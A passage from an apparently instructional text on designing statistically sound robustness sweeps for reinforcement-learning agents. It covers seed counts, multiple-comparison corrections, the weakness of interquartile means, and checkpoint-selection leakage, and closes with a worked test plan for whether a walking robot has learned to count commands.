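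Results from a few seeds can also agree or differ by chance. *CRAX* (2026) trained agents with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. But on two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first runs happened to be similar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs that differed only in their seeds into two groups of five, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016).

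Small samples can also miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN agents did very badly on a simple navigation task. A sample of ten agents will include none of these failures about 60% of the time, and its confidence interval will then be too narrow and will overstate performance.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose a number of seeds that keeps statistical errors acceptably rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

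16 × (σ / Δ)² seeds,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works this out for a σ of 5 points: 16 seeds per group for a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Shortcuts often produce much larger differences. With a σ of 20 points, about ten seeds per group are enough to detect a difference of 25.

Comparing the same agents at two levels takes about 8 × (s / Δ)² agents, where s is the standard deviation of their individual changes in score and Δ is the difference to detect. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating s from a pilot of about ten seeds and setting Δ to the smallest difference that would matter.

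### The cost of a sweep

Testing ten seeds for 100 episodes at each of nine levels takes 9,000 test episodes but only ten training runs. Having matched agents at all nine levels, including the training level, takes 90 training runs in total. Training usually takes far more compute than testing, so a sensible compromise is to train matched agents only at the two or three levels where the hypotheses' predictions differ most.

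Testing can take more compute than training. Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 trained attackers, with 1,000 episodes per attacker. Training a single agent took about two to three hours, but the attacks on 24 agents used about 33,000 CPU-hours, mostly because the attackers had to learn how to exploit each agent. A plain sweep needs no attacker training because it applies the same disturbances to every agent.

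If the budget is too small for an adequate experiment, Patterson and colleagues recommend asking a different question. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, similarly argue that reliable rankings of algorithms often require too much computation, and that controlled experiments on how an algorithm works can be informative on a smaller budget. A sweep designed around one suspected cue is one such experiment.

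### Testing several levels at once

If the test at each of eight held-out levels has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. Testing the same agents at every level usually makes this chance somewhat lower, but still well above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, leaving about 0.6% for each. In the ten-seed example, that widens the interval from 15 points either way to about 23. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Another solution, which avoids widening the interval, is to name one main comparison in advance, such as the change in success between 10% and 0%, and treat the rest of the curve as descriptive. If an unexpected dip appears at 15%, testing a new group of agents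 can show whether it is real.

### Averages that hide a shortcut

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends comparing algorithms over many tasks by their interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores. It reports this mean with bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the runs within each task.

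The interquartile mean is a poor choice for finding shortcuts. Suppose eight agents trained at 10% are tested with no disturbance. Two of them count commands and score zero, while the other six watch for the mark and score 100%. The ordinary mean is 75%, but the interquartile mean is 100% because it drops both agents that count. Patterson and colleagues make the same objection, using the example of DQN agents that learned to jump off a cliff in every episode. They consider the interquartile mean more useful for combining results across tasks when some are trivial and others nearly impossible.

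Published advice on bootstrap intervals also conflicts. Agarwal and colleagues found that they worked well with as few as ten runs per task, while Jordan and colleagues recommend at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment. They differ probably in part because Jordan and colleagues corrected for 112 comparisons, which requires much higher confidence levels. Agarwal and colleagues also pooled 26 games, so ten runs per game gave them 260 scores. In a sweep with ten seeds, each level has only ten scores, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs.

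With so few agents, the clearest report is a plot of every agent's curve. A second useful summary is the share of agents that score above some threshold τ at each level:

F(τ) = (number of agents scoring above τ) / (number of agents).

In the example with eight robots, F(80%) is 75% at zero disturbance. Agarwal and colleagues plot this share for all values of τ. Patterson and colleagues also suggest tolerance intervals, which estimate the range containing, say, 90% of all agents that the training method would produce. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, a tolerance interval doesn't shrink towards zero width as the sample grows, because the agents themselves differ.

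### Success, return and behaviour

Packer and colleagues noted that the return can change even when the agent still completes the task, so a sweep's results should include the success rate as well as the return.

The time limit also affects the score. Patterson and colleagues found that one algorithm looked better and less variable on MountainCar with a limit of 200 steps than with a limit of 10,000. In the walking task, with a limit of 110 commands, the robot that stops at the mark would run out of time in more than half of its episodes at 20%, so its curve would fall even though it uses no shortcut.

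Measures of behaviour can distinguish policies whose scores are too close to tell apart. At the 5% perturbation level, the counting robot succeeds 96% of the time and the camera robot always succeeds. But the counting robot still issues 100 commands before stopping, while the camera robot issues about 95. Over 100 episodes, the camera robot's average is accurate to within half a command, which is precise enough to show the difference clearly.

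### How held-out levels leak into training

A level is no longer held out if the experimenter uses its results to choose the agent. This can happen when choosing among checkpoints, the copies of an agent saved during training. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% at some level, and the experimenter tests each for 100 episodes and reports the best. The reported rate will average about 59%, by luck alone.

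Agarwal and colleagues found a case where this kind of selection reversed a conclusion. An Atari algorithm called CURL had seemed better than an older one called DER because CURL's developers reported maximum scores, while DER's score came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published result.

Selecting a checkpoint can also hide the shortcut in a sweep. If nine checkpoints count commands and one watches for the mark, choosing the checkpoint with the best score at 20% will pick the one that watches. Its flat curve will make it look as if training at 10% produces robots that use the camera, when it mostly produces robots that count. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes would correct for a lucky score, but it would not show that the other nine count.

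Andam and colleagues selected the agents they report in a similar way. They first chose agents by their undisturbed performance, then discarded those that did badly against 40 attackers, and reported the one with the best results under the full set of attacks. They describe this procedure openly, and it suits a search for a robust agent, but the results don't show how a typical agent from the same training would respond.

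The simplest protection is to choose all settings and checkpoints by performance at the training level. Always using the last checkpoint removes the need to choose one. If development requires some tests at other levels, the final sweep should use agents trained from new seeds and levels well away from those already tested. For example, holding back 19% gives little protection if results at 20% have guided the choices. Patterson and colleagues also recommend new seeds for the final evaluation after choosing an algorithm's settings, and insist that the seed should never be tuned.

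### A complete sweep for the walking robot

The following plan tests whether robots trained with 10% of their commands replaced have learned to count. As before, each robot must stop within eight paces of a mark 90 paces away, using at most 300 commands.

The experimenter trains ten agents at each of three levels (0%, 10% and 20%) with the same algorithm, settings and training time, and keeps the last checkpoint of each. Only results at an agent's own training level may influence the settings. All 30 agents then take the same test of 100 episodes at each of nine levels, for a total of 27,000 episodes and at most 8.1 million commands. The table gives the predictions for agents trained at 10%.

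| Commands replaced | Success if the robot counts | Commands issued if it watches for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90 |
| 1% | 26% | 91 |
| 2% | 60% | 92 |
| 5% | 96% | 95 |
| 10% (training level) | 99.5% | 100 |
| 15% | 84% | 106 |
| 20% | 36% | 113 |
| 30% | under 1% | 129 |
| 40% | under 1% | 150 |

A counting robot issues 100 commands at every level, and a robot that watches for the mark succeeds at every level. Before testing any trained agent, the experimenter runs a scripted version of each policy through the sweep. If the scripted counter doesn't reproduce the middle column, the simulator or the scoring program has a bug. With this check, nobody has to try out the held-out levels on a trained agent.

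The main measure is the change in the average number of commands issued from 0% to 20%. An agent that counts should show no change, while one that watches for the mark should show an increase of about 23. The experimenter classifies an agent as counting if the change is less than 5 in either direction and its success rate at 0% is below 50%, and as watching if the increase is more than 18 and its success rate is above 90% at both levels. Any other agent stays unclassified, and the experimenter examines its episodes individually. For instance, an agent that fails at 0% but issues far fewer commands there than at 20% isn't simply counting, and may be responding badly to unfamiliar observations.

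The groups trained at 0% and 20% provide a further check. If training produces agents that count commands, the 0% group should stop after 90 commands at every level, and the 20% group after about 113. These groups also serve as the matched agents at 0% and 20%.

If an agent seems to be counting its paces, a separate test moves the mark to 70 or 110 paces while keeping the perturbation level at 10%. An agent that counts will still stop after about 90 paces.

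The report should include all 30 curves, the average number of commands at each level, and how many agents in each group fell into each class, with Wilson intervals. Ten agents per group are too few to rule out an uncommon shortcut. If none of the ten agents trained at 10% is found to count, the interval for the share that do still extends to 28%. With 50 agents and none found to count, it would extend to about 7%.
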